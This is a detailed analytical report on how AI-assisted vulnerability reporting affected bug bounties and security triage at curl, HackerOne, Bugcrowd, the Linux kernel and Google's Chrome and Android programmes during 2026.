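The change of platform explains the quiet February quite well, since reports dropped when the team left HackerOne and picked up again when it returned. But it can't easily explain why the reports were better afterwards, because the slop of 2025 had come through HackerOne and didn't come back with the other reports. HackerOne had told Stenberg in 2025 that it was working on improvements, so it may have helped raise the quality somewhat.

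Stenberg credits better tools. After his April post, somebody asked online what curl had changed to get better reports, and he replied under his username, bagder, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Removing a reward can drive away people who send invented reports, but it doesn't explain why the remaining reports included more real bugs and better reproducers. People from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Django and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend, and those projects can't all have ended a bounty that winter. His poll was informal, and people with the same experience were more likely to answer, but curl's improvement probably didn't have a purely local cause.

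The main difficulty with this explanation is how sudden the change looked. Stenberg dates it to curl's return to HackerOne in March, while models improve over many months. The change may have looked sudden partly because curl had so few reports in February that nobody could have seen the quality rising.

Better tools are therefore probably the main reason the reports improved, and ending the bounty probably made the fabricated ones disappear faster. curl's figures alone are not enough to determine how much each contributed. If another project kept its bounty through the same months and its fabricated reports disappeared anyway, that would be good evidence that the money hardly mattered.

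The effect on the load is much clearer. Reports were already becoming more frequent while curl paid for them, and they became even more frequent after it stopped. A programme that ends its rewards because it gets too many reports is unlikely to get fewer for long.

curl also doesn't seem to have lost many true reports by ending the bounty. The project had published 188 CVEs in the 28 years from its first release to 11 May 2026, according to Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*. It published 27 more by early September and announced another 22 for October, a total of 49 in about five months. The bounty had brought in 87 confirmed vulnerabilities in nearly seven years, by Stenberg's final count. Companies that sell or develop AI tools found some of the 49, so not all of them came from volunteers, but curl paid for none of them.

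Researchers may be less willing to report flaws in other projects without a bounty. Nearly everybody uses curl, so a CVE in it impresses employers and customers, and that may be reward enough. Someone who reports a flaw in an obscure Google library for free gets much less out of it.

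## HackerOne, Bugcrowd and the Internet Bug Bounty

curl's volunteers checked every report themselves, even when it came through HackerOne. A company can instead pay HackerOne, or its rival Bugcrowd, to do most of the checking. The platforms therefore employ many of the people who have to read AI-generated reports.

HackerOne sells this work as Hai Triage. AI agents first look for reports that are out of scope, incomplete or duplicates of earlier ones, and ask the researcher for missing details. An analyst then tries to reproduce the flaw. If the analyst succeeds, the client gets a summary with the flaw's severity, its impact and steps to reproduce it. The platform also deals with the researcher, including in disputes over a verdict. The client's engineers still have to fix the flaw.

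The client pays for all of this. In HackerOne's listing on the marketplace run by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, a fixed subscription covers triage, software and access to researchers. Rewards come out of a separate pool, and the client pays extra only if rewards exceed it. A false report therefore adds nothing to the client's bill, but HackerOne has to pay somebody to check it or find a cheaper way to reject it, so the company has a strong reason to automate. Clients still have some work to do. Sophos, a security company that runs its bounty through a platform, finds validation a burden and thinks AI has made it dramatically worse.

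### The Internet Bug Bounty

Few open source projects can afford rewards. The Internet Bug Bounty, which HackerOne runs, pooled money from software companies to pay people who found flaws in widely used open source software. HackerOne says the fund began in 2013, while InfoWorld says it began in 2012 and has paid more than $1.5 million, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. That is roughly $110,000 a year across all projects, about a third of what Google's open source programme paid in 2025.

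Under the rules that HackerOne (2026) has since replaced with a pause notice, a finder could claim a reward from the fund only after reporting the flaw to the project and after the maintainers had confirmed it, fixed it and published an advisory crediting the finder. The finder received 80% of the reward and the project received 20%. If several people had reported the same flaw, only the first could claim.

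These rules protected the fund from paying for false reports, because a made-up flaw almost never gets a fix and an advisory, though it could still waste the maintainers' time. They didn't protect the fund from a rise in true reports, since it had to pay for each one.

HackerOne stopped taking new claims for the Internet Bug Bounty on 27 March 2026 but continued to process existing ones. It said that AI-assisted research was finding more flaws, faster, and that the "balance between findings and remediation capacity" in open source had shifted. The notice doesn't mention false reports, whereas Google's reason for its own pause six months later was that the vast majority of automated submissions were invalid. Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026) took HackerOne to mean that projects could no longer keep up with either reading reports or fixing flaws, but HackerOne wrote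 only about fixing.

The two problems need different remedies. A filter that rejected every false report would have solved most of Google's stated problem but done little for the Internet Bug Bounty, where maintainers had already removed false reports before anyone claimed a bounty.

The fund couldn't do much to help maintainers keep up with the flaws people were finding, because it spent 80% of its money on discovery and 20% on fixes. If a minor flaw earned $500, the project received $100. That pays for less than an hour and a half of an engineer's time at the $72 an hour Contrast Security assumed, and curl's team could spend days just assessing a report. Projects also received the money only after maintainers had finished the work.

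HackerOne may also have worried about the cost. In about five months of 2026, curl announced 49 vulnerabilities for which nobody could claim a reward. Even at $500 each, rewards for them would have totaled $24,500, more than a fifth of what the fund paid in an average year for all its projects. However, the notice doesn't say that money was short. HackerOne also has a commercial reason to describe fixing as the bottleneck, since it sells a service that writes plans for fixes.

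HackerOne gave no date for reopening the fund. It still offers open source projects a free edition of its platform with AI-assisted triage. It has also joined Patch the Planet, an initiative where people check the results of AI-assisted research and send verified fixes to open source maintainers. Verified fixes are closer to what maintainers lack, provided they have time to review them.

### Projects and companies that stopped paying

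Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers, had taken part in the Internet Bug Bounty since 2016. It is a volunteer project with no budget for rewards, so it had to stop paying them when the fund did. According to Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*, the project still accepts reports through HackerOne and has kept the same response times and release process. It will consider paying rewards again if it gets dedicated funding.

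In principle, Node.js is a better test than curl of whether rewards attract bad reports, because it lost its bounty through a decision made outside the project and didn't change platforms at the same time. But Node.js has also introduced a minimum Signal, HackerOne's measure of the quality of a person's past reports, and this could reduce bad reports too.

Nextcloud, which makes software for storing and sharing files, paused its bounty in April 2026 and blamed a "massive increase of low-quality reports". Computing reported that Nextcloud hoped to relaunch it once it had better filters. Intel's switch to unpaid reports, which Arntz described, reportedly had a similar cause.

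### What the platforms' figures measure

Bugcrowd wrote on 10 March 2026 that its queues had grown by more than 334% in three weeks, a period that therefore began in mid-February. Computing instead reported that submissions to Bugcrowd had more than quadrupled in three weeks of March, which probably overstates the rise in submissions.

A queue can grow much faster than the number of submissions. Suppose a platform receives and checks 1,000 reports a week and has 1,000 waiting. If 2,100 a week then arrive for three weeks and the staff can't work any faster, the queue grows by 330%, although weekly submissions have only about doubled. HackerOne also saw reports at least double from February, so the two platforms may have had a similar experience.

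Bugcrowd blamed the growth almost entirely on low-quality submissions with little evidence and templated text. Bugcrowd knows its queue better than anyone else does, but queued reports have not yet been fully checked, so it was probably judging them partly by how they looked.

HackerOne's figures cover a longer period, but they count different things.

| Period | What HackerOne counted | Change on the year before |
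|---|---|---|
| July 2024 to June 2025 | 84,900 valid reports | Up 7% |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | 92,194 valid reports | Up about 9% |
| Spring 2026 | All reports | Up 76% |
| July to September 2026 | All reports | Up 130% |

The first figure comes from HackerOne's *9th Edition Hacker-Powered Security Report 2025/2026*, so it is not a total for the calendar year 2025. The period it covers ends seven months before the surge. By then, fully autonomous AI agents had submitted just over 560 valid reports, less than 1% of the total, according to HackerOne (2025).

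Kara Sprague, HackerOne's chief executive, gave the 76% figure in McKinsey's *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity*. Sprague added that the share of valid reports had held steady, so the number of real vulnerabilities had also risen.

The annual total in HackerOne (2026) makes this hard to accept without qualification. If valid reports had been flat until January and then 76% higher from February to June, the year's total would have risen by about 32%, but it rose by only 9%. Payments to researchers rose by 26% in the first half of 2026, also much less than the number of reports. It seems more likely that the valid share fell, at least for a while, although some valid reports may still have been waiting for a verdict in June, and the average reward may have changed. In November HackerOne's head of operations wrote that the ratio of good reports to bad was "improving",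 which suggests that it had got worse earlier (Lee (2026), in *Navigating the AI Wave*).

Lee also reports that public programmes received more of the surge than private ones, and that those covering open source code had even higher submission rates. Several researchers would run the same AI scanners on the same repositories, which produced more duplicates. Google's programme is public and covers open source code, so duplicates may well account for a good part of the submissions that Google called invalid.

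HackerOne found that the number of valid reports still open rose by 131% between 2024 and 2026, even though the average time to fix a flaw fell from 135 days to 62. In a stable queue, the number of open reports equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one stays open. By that formula, valid reports would have had to arrive about five times as fast, but arrivals rose by about 16% over the two years.

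The most likely explanation is that the average includes only fixed flaws. A team that quickly fixes this month's easy flaws and leaves last year's difficult ones open will improve its average while its backlog grows. The companies in these figures employ engineers and can hire more, so a volunteer project will probably fall behind sooner.

Microsoft handles its own reports, and its figures show that both false and true reports can be a problem. *Needle problem?* (Ellis, 2026), by Bugcrowd founder Casey Ellis, relays the figures from a conference talk. Microsoft's submissions had grown tenfold to about 10,000 a month. The share with "nothing to fix" had peaked at 42% and fallen to 24%, and an engineer needed at least an hour to establish that a reported problem didn't exist.

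If 24% of reports contain nothing to fix, Microsoft's staff spend at least 2,400 hours a month on them, the work of about fifteen full-time engineers. Before the number of reports rose, they would have spent fewer hours than that even if every report had been empty. Somebody also has to deal with the other 7,600 reports a month, which presumably describe something real, although some must be duplicates.

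### Restricting who can submit

Bugcrowd traced its bad reports to several kinds of submitter, including novices who submitted an AI agent's work without checking it and people who ran automated systems that sent reports in bulk. Sophos's security chief, Ross McKerchar, described similar groups to the Financial Times, but said agents were sometimes misleading experienced researchers too.

Bugcrowd also found accounts that seemed to belong to security companies training their own AI. These companies sent thin reports from several fake accounts and used Bugcrowd's verdicts as free labels to teach a model which findings were valid. The simple cost model, in which people file reports to earn a bounty, doesn't account for such companies. They gain from every verdict, including a rejection, so a lower bounty would hardly deter them.

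In March, Bugcrowd began permanently banning accounts for this kind of farming. Account owners must prove their identity after ten invalid reports. If the ten were consecutive and were unchecked AI output, Bugcrowd may suspend the account for 30 days. It also penalises people who use automation to claim common flaws as soon as a programme opens, before they can show any impact.

By May Bugcrowd had decided to check identities before people submitted to its managed bounties, since banned users could open new accounts. Users must now submit every report through a browser after passing a CAPTCHA, a test meant to stop automated programs. Bugcrowd also limits how many reports an account with a poor record can have open at once.

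The limit on open reports restricts submissions most when triagers are busiest, because each report stays open longer. Somebody who may have three reports open can file three a day if each gets a verdict within a day, but only three a week if each takes a week. A newcomer who has found a real flaw may have to wait to report it because earlier reports are still in the queue.

HackerOne made similar changes. It let programmes set a minimum Signal, and between July and September it began to require proof of identity for all programmes that pay. Both platforms still let people who haven't proved their identity report flaws through unpaid disclosure programmes.

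Ellis accepts such restrictions as a way to gain time, but calls them a Band-Aid. A flaw is a risk whoever finds it, so turning the finder away because the platform is busy leaves the risk in place. Ellis would rather improve researchers' tools and training, and rethink how triage works. The argument is strong for valid reports, but a platform can't know in advance which reports are valid, and training won't influence a company that sends bad ones on purpose.

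### Closing reports automatically

Someone still has to read the reports that come in after identity checks, so over the summer HackerOne began letting its agents close reports without a human decision if they were clearly spam, duplicates, outside the rules or merely informative. By November the agents were handling close to half of all reports. The agents and extra staff helped HackerOne process about 2.4 times as many reports in October as a year earlier. That month, the company validated 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours.

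HackerOne, which sells the agents, claims that they match or beat human analysts on these simpler decisions, but Lee gives no error rate to support this. Clients also need to know how many closed reports described real flaws. If the agents closed 5,000 reports in a month and were wrong about 1% of them, 50 real flaws would go unfixed.

The best public measurement still comes from Elastic, a HackerOne client, whose own triage system agreed with human decisions 85% of the time. Elastic's team wrote that it wasn't comfortable with an AI system closing bounty reports by itself, "and neither should you be". Yet Elastic relies on HackerOne's AI as a first filter, and its own system receives only the reports that HackerOne's AI recommends for validation. The 85% figure therefore doesn't measure how many real flaws the first filter misses.

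Elastic's experience also suggests that a platform's agents need to know a lot about each client. Several Elastic features are designed to fetch data from an address that the user supplies. In most products, it would be a vulnerability if a stranger could make the server do this. About 40% of the denial-of-service reports that Elastic receives describe overwhelming a server with thousands of requests. Elastic's rules exclude these attacks, but a single request that crashes the server counts as a valid bug. A general-purpose model could easily misjudge both kinds of report.

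In more than 30% of analyses, early versions of Elastic's system also repeated the report's wording without checking it. The most effective improvement was giving the system Elastic's past acceptance rate for each type of report. HackerOne may be able to do this well because it has far more past reports than any client, but a rule that suits one client can be wrong for another.

In Elastic's tests, when an AI system recommended trying to reproduce a reported flaw, reproduction confirmed the flaw only about half the time. The other reports often described an old version without the latest fixes, or normal behaviour under an unusual configuration.

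Researchers can contest an agent's closure of a report by commenting on it, which makes HackerOne send it back to a person. The client can also reopen it. This should save many good reports by people who understand their own findings, but it won't help when the sender was passing on a chatbot's discovery and has already lost interest. An automated system can write a comment as easily as it wrote the report, so spammers could send every closed report back to a human unless HackerOne also limits comments.

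Lee acknowledges that researchers disagreed with some decisions, and credits their feedback with much of the improvement in accuracy. HackerOne hasn't published how often those researchers were right. Ellis has seen many bounty hunters rant at triagers, and thinks some of their frustration is justified but the attacks on individuals are not. Triagers have to make hard judgments about more reports than anyone planned for.

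Like CERT/CC's analysts, Bugcrowd's triagers gave plausible reports the benefit of the doubt, because the company had designed its queues to almost never reject a real flaw. Ellis still thinks the principle is right, partly because a researcher whose report is wrongly rejected may stop reporting to that company. *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw* (Leong, 2026) describes a case where a real flaw apparently got lost among the bad reports.

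### Paying less for routine findings

The platforms expect to keep paying people, but for different work. Sprague predicts that familiar types of bug will earn less because automated tools find them easily (Zorz, 2026, *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*). People still have an advantage with flaws that depend on how a business works, such as a refund process that a customer can abuse. Of 408 researchers HackerOne surveyed, 68% said AI had pushed them towards more complex bugs with higher rewards. GitHub (2026) changed its rewards for reports made from 27 July and wants to encourage "deep, thoughtful research".

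This makes sense for a company that can run the automated tools itself, because it can find the routine flaws for the price of a scan and save its bounty for the rest. HackerOne earns money from both approaches, since it sells automated testing as well as access to researchers.

It works less well for open source. A volunteer project can perhaps afford the scan, but its maintainers rarely have time to check hundreds of findings.

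## The Linux kernel: a flood without a bounty

curl and the Internet Bug Bounty could at least stop paying. The Linux kernel project pays no bounty of its own, and its security team still received more than ten times as many reports in early 2026 as it had two years earlier.

The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system. It controls the hardware and keeps programs out of each other's memory, and it runs on Android phones and most of the world's servers. Linus Torvalds created it and still decides what goes into each release. Greg Kroah-Hartman maintains the stable releases and belongs to both the security team and the team that issues CVEs. In *Linux in the Land of LLMs*, he counted 5,221 developers from more than 375 employers in 2025, so the project has far more people than curl to share the work.

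### How the kernel handles reports

Reporters run a script that lists the maintainers of the faulty code, then email them. Under the rules in the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, newcomers also copy in the security team, a private email list of officers who help check reports and develop fixes. Maintainers prefer to release a fix as soon as it is ready. A reporter or an affected company can ask for an embargo, a period of secrecy in which others prepare to install the fix. An embargo can last at most 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases.

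Many reporters skipped the script and wrote only to the security team. Willy Tarreau, who works on the security list and has written most of its recent rules, estimated in April 2026 that 80% of the team's work was finding the affected code, looking up its maintainers, forwarding the report and answering the reporter (Tarreau 2026, *Documentation*). By this estimate, most of the team's work did not involve checking whether reports were true, so even a perfect filter for false reports would have left the team forwarding all the true ones.

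A separate team assigns CVEs. According to Lusk's *The Linux kernel wanted to be a CNA*, kernel developers complained that outside organisations issued CVEs for their code slowly, with mistakes, and often without asking them. In 2024 the project gained the authority to issue its own. Kroah-Hartman set up a tool that scans fixes marked for the stable releases and generates CVE entries from them.

The team's policy is to be "overly cautious and assign CVE numbers to any bugfix that they identify", because it is often unclear at the time whether an attacker could use the bug. A reader commenting on *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026) quoted this policy and gave the example of a CVE for a bug that occurs only if the data structures on a disk are already corrupt. Somebody who can corrupt them has usually compromised the system already. The curl project spent months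 resisting a CVE for a bug that hardly anyone could exploit, whereas the kernel team would probably have issued one routinely.

### Outside rewards

A few outside organisations do pay for kernel flaws. Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative buys flaws from researchers and reports them to the developers. In October 2026 it apparently posted several unpatched kernel flaws to a public mailing list by mistake, including two with a CVSS score of 9.0, according to Slashdot's *Several Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities Accidentally Posted To Public Kernel Mailing List* (2026). Google has also paid for working kernel exploits in the past, through a contest called kernelCTF.

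These programmes reward serious flaws that somebody has shown to be exploitable. They may explain some of the effort skilled people put into the kernel, but are unlikely to explain hundreds of reports about minor bugs.

### From slop to duplicates

The best figures for the security list come from Tarreau, quoted in Willison (2026). About two years before his comment, the list received two or three reports a week. Over the following year that rose to about ten a week, with AI slop accounting for the increase. From the beginning of 2026, the list received five to ten a day. Most of these were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers to handle them.

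Kroah-Hartman described the same change in March, in The Register's *Linux Maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman Says AI Tools Now Useful, Finding Real Bugs*. He said the slop had been "kind of funny" and hadn't really worried the team. Then "something happened a month ago, and the world switched", and the reports began to describe real bugs. He didn't know why. Briefly's *Linux kernel czar says AI bug reports aren't slop anymore* reproduces a part of the interview in which he suggested that either the tools had improved or more people had started looking. He also thought the kernel team was large enough to handle the increase.

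Torvalds sounded much less relaxed two months later. Announcing a test version of Linux 7.1 on 17 May, he wrote that the flood of AI reports had made the security list "almost entirely unmanageable, with enormous duplication", as GamingOnLinux (2026) reported. He complained that different people kept finding the same bugs. A private list makes this worse because reporters can't see each other's reports. Posting as greg k-h (2026), Kroah-Hartman had written in April that different groups were reporting the same flaw within the few days it took to merge a fix.

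A report can also be "correct" about a bug but wrong to call it a vulnerability. According to the Linux kernel documentation, most bugs reported through the security team are ordinary bugs that people mistook for security bugs because they didn't know the kernel's threat model, which sets out the attackers the kernel is supposed to resist.

The models also make plain mistakes. Kroah-Hartman said in a mid-2026 talk, *LLMs and the kernel security process*, that the best ones are "still wrong ¼ the time".

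But a team that ignored the whole flood of reports would have missed some very important findings. Over about two weeks in April and May, researchers using AI-assisted tools found three flaws, known as Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and Fragnesia, that could let an ordinary user gain greater privileges. *Why Linux Kernel Developers Are Turning to Rust Now* (LinuxTeck, 2026) lists versions from 4.14 to 6.19.12 as affected, which covers years of releases.

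### What the figure of 1,500 counts

In late August, Kroah-Hartman shared a chart of CVEs to advertise a September talk. It showed an average of about 500 per release from Linux 6.9 to 6.19, more than 1,000 from 7.0 onwards, and more than 1,500 for 7.2. TechSpot (2026) wrote that AI tools had caught most of the bugs in recent releases. That may well be true, but the chart counts CVEs by the release that fixed them, regardless of who or what found them, so it doesn't show that AI found 1,500 vulnerabilities or that anyone reported that many in September.

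Several other kernel figures look similar but measure different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 5 to 10 a day, early 2026 | Reports to the private security list, including duplicates |
| More than 1,500 for Linux 7.2 | CVEs for bugs fixed in that release |
| 100 a week in 2025, about 13 a day in May 2026 | CVE numbers issued |
| 432 in two days, July 2026 | CVEs published in one burst |

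A new release comes out every eight or nine weeks. At five to ten reports a day, the security list would receive roughly 300 to 600 in that time. Even if each report had led to its own CVE, most of the 1,500 CVEs must have come from fixes that never went through the list. Some will have come from public reports, and others from developers who found bugs in their own code.

The rate at which the team issues numbers has not risen as the chart has. Thirteen a day is 91 a week, slightly fewer than in 2025, although the number per release had doubled by then. The team probably spent part of 2025 giving numbers to older fixes, since the project only began tracking CVEs in 2024. For the same reason, Kroah-Hartman warned in an online thread that historical figures are hard to compare. Stenberg, posting as bagder, had started the thread by asking for a chart. He coloured the recent rise red in his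 own version, but Kroah-Hartman saw it as good news, because developers were "fixing lots of old debt" and not adding more buggy code than before.

He has a good argument, since a CVE number doesn't make a flaw more dangerous. But the numbers still create work for the people who run Linux. Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Team Publishes 432 CVEs In Two Days* points out that after the burst of 432, they had to determine which flaws affected their systems and which updates they needed. Most kernel CVEs are low-priority or affect obsolete code, but someone has to read them to identify which ones do.

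This year maintainers deleted a batch of old drivers and all of the kernel's support for ISDN, an old digital telephone standard. The deleted code had contained dozens of CVEs. Removing code that nobody uses any more takes little effort overall, because it also prevents every future report about that code. Google could do the same with some of its abandoned experiments.

### Rules for AI-assisted reports

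The project has kept accepting reports but has tried to make reporters do more of the work. It first made a small change in November 2025, when Tarreau strengthened the rule that reports must be in plain text, because AI-generated ones were arriving full of formatting tags. In April 2026 Tarreau added a list of what a report should contain, and explained that the team spent much of its effort "begging reporters for patch proposals". Most reporters were happy to write a patch but hadn't known it would help.

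In May, Tarreau added a section on AI. Reporters must put a short summary first and stick to consequences they can verify. They should also have their tool write a reproducer and a fix, and test both before sending anything. If they can't test a fix because it needs rare hardware, the bug probably isn't a security matter. The same month, Tarreau proposed a separate file describing the threat model, to help reporters tell vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs.

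By September the project had also written instructions for AI tools. Reporters should have their assistant read the rules, check that the bug is real, and write a fix that compiles without warnings. The assistant must then start its report with a temporary section that lists the correct recipients and reminds the reporter to check their email settings. This is a clever way to reach people who won't read the rules, but it works only if they tell the assistant to read them or it does so unprompted.

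The rules place the burden of proof on the reporter. The project doesn't count a bug that nobody can reproduce as a security bug, because it considers such a bug unexploitable. That reasoning isn't strictly true, since some bugs depend on timing and appear only once in thousands of attempts, but the rule spares maintainers much of the work of disproving reports.

Torvalds merged a further revision in November, which *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026) describes. First-time reporters must send one report and wait until somebody confirms that it is in good shape before sending more. Anyone who takes more than seven days to answer a question will probably have their report dropped. The revision also removed the security team's address from two other pages of kernel documentation. Tarreau suspected that so many reporters had never seen the rules because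 they found the address on those pages.

The limit on first reports resembles the limits on Bugcrowd and Immunefi, but it burdens honest newcomers less. A newcomer with one real flaw can report it immediately, while someone with forty findings from a scan must first show that they can write one good report.

### Why AI-found bugs count as public

The most unusual rule requires reporters to treat any bug they found with AI as already public. In the security team's experience, several researchers find such bugs at about the same time, often on the same day. If several researchers have found a bug, an attacker with the same tools may have too, and an embargo only delays the fix.

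Under the May version, reporters posted their reports to a public list but held back the reproducer. Now they post the fix instead, with a description that leaves out how to exploit the bug. They send the full report and the reproducer privately to the maintainers, with a reference to the public fix. *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes the project's promise that people who do this "will never be blamed for it".

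Anyone else who finds the same bug can then see that a fix exists. A public fix also goes through automated tests and review that a private one would miss. But the rule reduces duplicates only if people search the list before they report a bug. Attackers can also search the list, and a fix can reveal the flaw.

Kroah-Hartman's slides suggest that secrecy has little value left. They give the average time before attackers exploit a flaw as 63 days in 2018, 5 days in 2024 and minus 7 days in 2026, presumably meaning that exploitation now tends to start before a fix is available. However, this average can only include flaws that somebody exploits, so it is weak evidence about the many kernel bugs that no attacker has touched.

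curl decides by severity, and keeps high and critical flaws private. The kernel decides by how somebody found the bug, so a critical flaw can go straight to a public list if AI helped to find it. This would be a mistake for a flaw that only one team could find, for example after weeks of work with its own tools. Tarreau, in the post that Willison quotes, said duplicates were arriving daily, but the team hasn't published what share of AI-found bugs they make up, so it is hard to tell how common such flaws are. Reporters who want an embargo also have a reason to hide that they used AI, as many did when curl asked.

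### Fixes instead of reports

Asking for patches has brought in more patches. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* reports that Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the kernel's networking code, and his colleagues handled 648 patches for Linux 7.3. He wrote, "We are completely overwhelmed," and estimated that AI had driven a third to a half of the patches, and that these were low-priority fixes, clean-ups and clarifications.

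In November Torvalds was more hopeful, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*. He thought the flood might be settling, partly because BPF, the part of the kernel that lets small programs run inside it, had received more AI-written fixes than AI bug reports. A good fix saves a maintainer from writing one. But this was one part of the kernel in one test version, and Kicinski's experience suggests that reviewing fixes can overwhelm a team just as reading reports can.

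### The $12.5 million

In March 2026 Google, Anthropic, AWS, Microsoft, OpenAI and others gave $12.5 million to improve open source security through the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that employs Kroah-Hartman. OpenSSF and Alpha-Omega, another open source security project, manage the money. CSO Online reported that the two projects would use it to provide AI tools that help maintainers deal with AI-generated reports. Kroah-Hartman welcomed OpenSSF's help but said that grant funding alone would not solve the problem.

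The sum is small for what the managers hope to do. It would pay for about 83 years of one engineer's work at the $150,000 a year that Contrast Security assumed. Alpha-Omega's co-founder Michael Winser spoke of helping "hundreds of thousands of projects". Split among 200,000 projects, the sum comes to about $60 each, which would pay for less than an hour of that engineer's time. Tools that many projects can share are therefore a sensible use of the money, though maintainers still have to check the results.

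By early December there seemed to be no public account of which projects the money had helped or how many hours it had saved. Kroah-Hartman's slides mention funding for a full-time developer to help the kernel's security list but don't name the funder, so this may or may not be part of the $12.5 million.

### What the kernel shows about payment

A project can attract a flood of reports, including false ones, without offering money. Slop alone took the kernel's list from two or three reports a week to about ten.

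Kroah-Hartman dated the improvement in kernel reports to about February 2026, within weeks of the improvement Stenberg noticed at curl. Unlike curl, the kernel had no bounty to end and hadn't moved to another platform. This makes it more likely that better tools, or more skilled people using them, were the main reason curl's reports improved too.

Bounties may still increase the number of reports. The kernel has about 200 times as much code as curl, but it received about ten reports a week during its slop period, while curl received nine in one week of December 2025. Relative to its size, curl attracted far more reports while it was paying bounties. The bounty may be part of the reason, but curl also had a simple web form, and a small program is easier to scan.

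People who report kernel flaws can also gain recognition. The project credits them by name in the fix, and because almost any fix can get a CVE, even a minor bug can give them one to show an employer. A flaw with a memorable name, such as Copy Fail, brings its finders much more attention. AI companies also benefit from publicity. Anthropic announced in February that its model had found flaws in the kernel, and TechSpot credits a model from the Chinese company Z.ai with helping to find more than 1,000 critical flaws across open source projects.

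The kernel is therefore a good test of what happens without a bounty, though not without any reward at all. Nobody has published a breakdown of who sends its reports, so it's unknown how many people want credit, how many are promoting a product, and how many simply believe a chatbot has found something the maintainers should know about.

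## Chrome and Android: Google changes what it pays for

Google runs separate bounties for Chrome and Android, and the Android bounty also covers Pixel phones. AI-assisted reports surged in both programmes too, but Google kept them open and changed the rewards. Around the end of April 2026, five months before it paused product reports in the OSS VRP, Google raised the top rewards for Android and cut most standard rewards for Chrome, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*.

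### Old and new rewards

The 2025 amounts below come from Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* and the Android rules in force in March 2025. All are maximums except the $500.

| Finding | 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-click takeover of a Pixel's Titan M security chip, with persistence | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| The same without persistence | $500,000 | $750,000 |
| Full exploit chain against Chrome | $250,000 | $250,000 |
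| Basic memory flaw in Chrome's renderer | $7,000 | $500, before multipliers |

An exploit chain is an attack that usually combines several vulnerabilities to get past successive defences until the attacker can run code or steal data. If the attack has persistence, the attacker keeps control after the phone restarts. A zero-click attack needs no action from the victim. For example, the Google Messages app transcribes incoming audio messages before the user touches them, so an attacker can reach a flaw in the audio decoder just by sending a message (Google Project Zero, 2026).

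The renderer is the part of Chrome that processes web pages. It runs in a sandbox, so an attacker who takes it over usually needs another flaw to reach the rest of the computer. Google multiplies the new $500 base reward if an attacker can easily reach the flaw or do a lot with it.

Researchers complained that some Chrome rewards had fallen to a tenth of their previous amount. The table shows a steeper drop, from $7,000 to $500, but it compares the old maximum with the new starting amount. Google also withdrew bonuses it had introduced in 2025 for researchers who could run their own code in the renderer, or read and write its memory freely.

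### Less analysis, more proof

Google reasoned in its announcement that AI had made it "significantly easier to take a test case and explain the root cause" (quoted in Paganini, 2026, *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*). It said AI had also made it easier to suggest a fix and to find variants, meaning the same mistake elsewhere in the code.

Under the 2025 rules, researchers earned more for this kind of work. A high-quality Android report had to include a full analysis of the root cause, and Chrome's rules listed that analysis and a suggested patch among the signs of a good report. Google's tools can now produce both from a working test case, so Google has little reason to pay outsiders for them. For Chrome, it prefers a short report with "only a reproducer and the necessary artifacts", the files it needs to confirm the flaw and send it to the right engineers.

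In both programmes, Google still pays a lot for what it considers hard. Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million* reports that Google said it was giving priority to categories that "remain more challenging for automated AI tooling to find". For example, Google pays a bonus of up to $250,128 for defeating MiraclePtr, a Chrome defence against use-after-free flaws, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released.

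Under the new rules, Google strongly encourages Android researchers, but not Chrome researchers, to include a patch. This is a little odd if AI has made fixes easy. Google doesn't seem to have explained the difference, but its tools for drafting fixes may work better on Chrome than on Android.

Google also narrowed which reports it accepts about the Linux kernel, which Android phones run on. It now concentrates on the components it maintains, and accepts reports of other kernel flaws only with concrete proof that somebody can exploit them on Android or its devices. This keeps out many accurate reports of harmless bugs, but some of the people who would have sent them to Google will presumably send them to the kernel's maintainers.

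### A response to true reports

Lower rewards do little to deter people who spend about $1 on each false report, since even a $500 reward covers the cost of 500 attempts. The cuts make more sense as a response to valid reports, which had become plentiful.

By March 2026 Chrome had received more bug reports than in all of 2025, Android Authority reported. In a July post excerpted in skybrian-links' *How we’re making Chrome and the web safer in the AI Era*, Google's Chrome team said it had fixed 1,072 security bugs in versions 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. Chrome 156 fixed another 353 in October, about four fifths of them memory errors, according to Arghire (2026), *Memory Bugs Account for Most of Chrome's 353 New Security Fixes*.

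Google found many of these flaws itself and owes no rewards for those. If outsiders had reported all 1,072 and Google had paid $7,000 for each, it would have spent $7.5 million on the flaws in two versions of Chrome, about twice the $3.7 million that SecurityWeek says it paid Chrome researchers in all of 2025. At $500 each, it would have paid $536,000.

A report is also worth less to Google if Google's own tools would have found the flaw a week later. Even the 2025 rules said that Google probably wouldn't pay for a report of a problem it would have fixed anyway.

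### Whether Google is saving money

Google's bounty programmes paid more than 700 researchers $17.1 million in 2025, over 40% more than in 2024. TechRadar puts the total since 2010 at over $81 million. In its spring announcement, Google said it might pay less for a single report but expected the total for 2026 to increase. Paganini writes that the changes were not about cutting costs.

The forecast covers all of Google's programmes, so it doesn't settle the matter. If Chrome payments fell by half, a 14% rise in the others would make up for it. The higher Android maximums also cost Google nothing until somebody earns one. By early December, Google did not appear to have published a total for 2026, so nobody outside the company could check.

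Even if the total rises, individual researchers may earn less. Someone who made a living finding ordinary memory flaws in Chrome can't easily switch to attacking security chips, and a full exploit chain can take months to build and may earn nothing.

### The October increase

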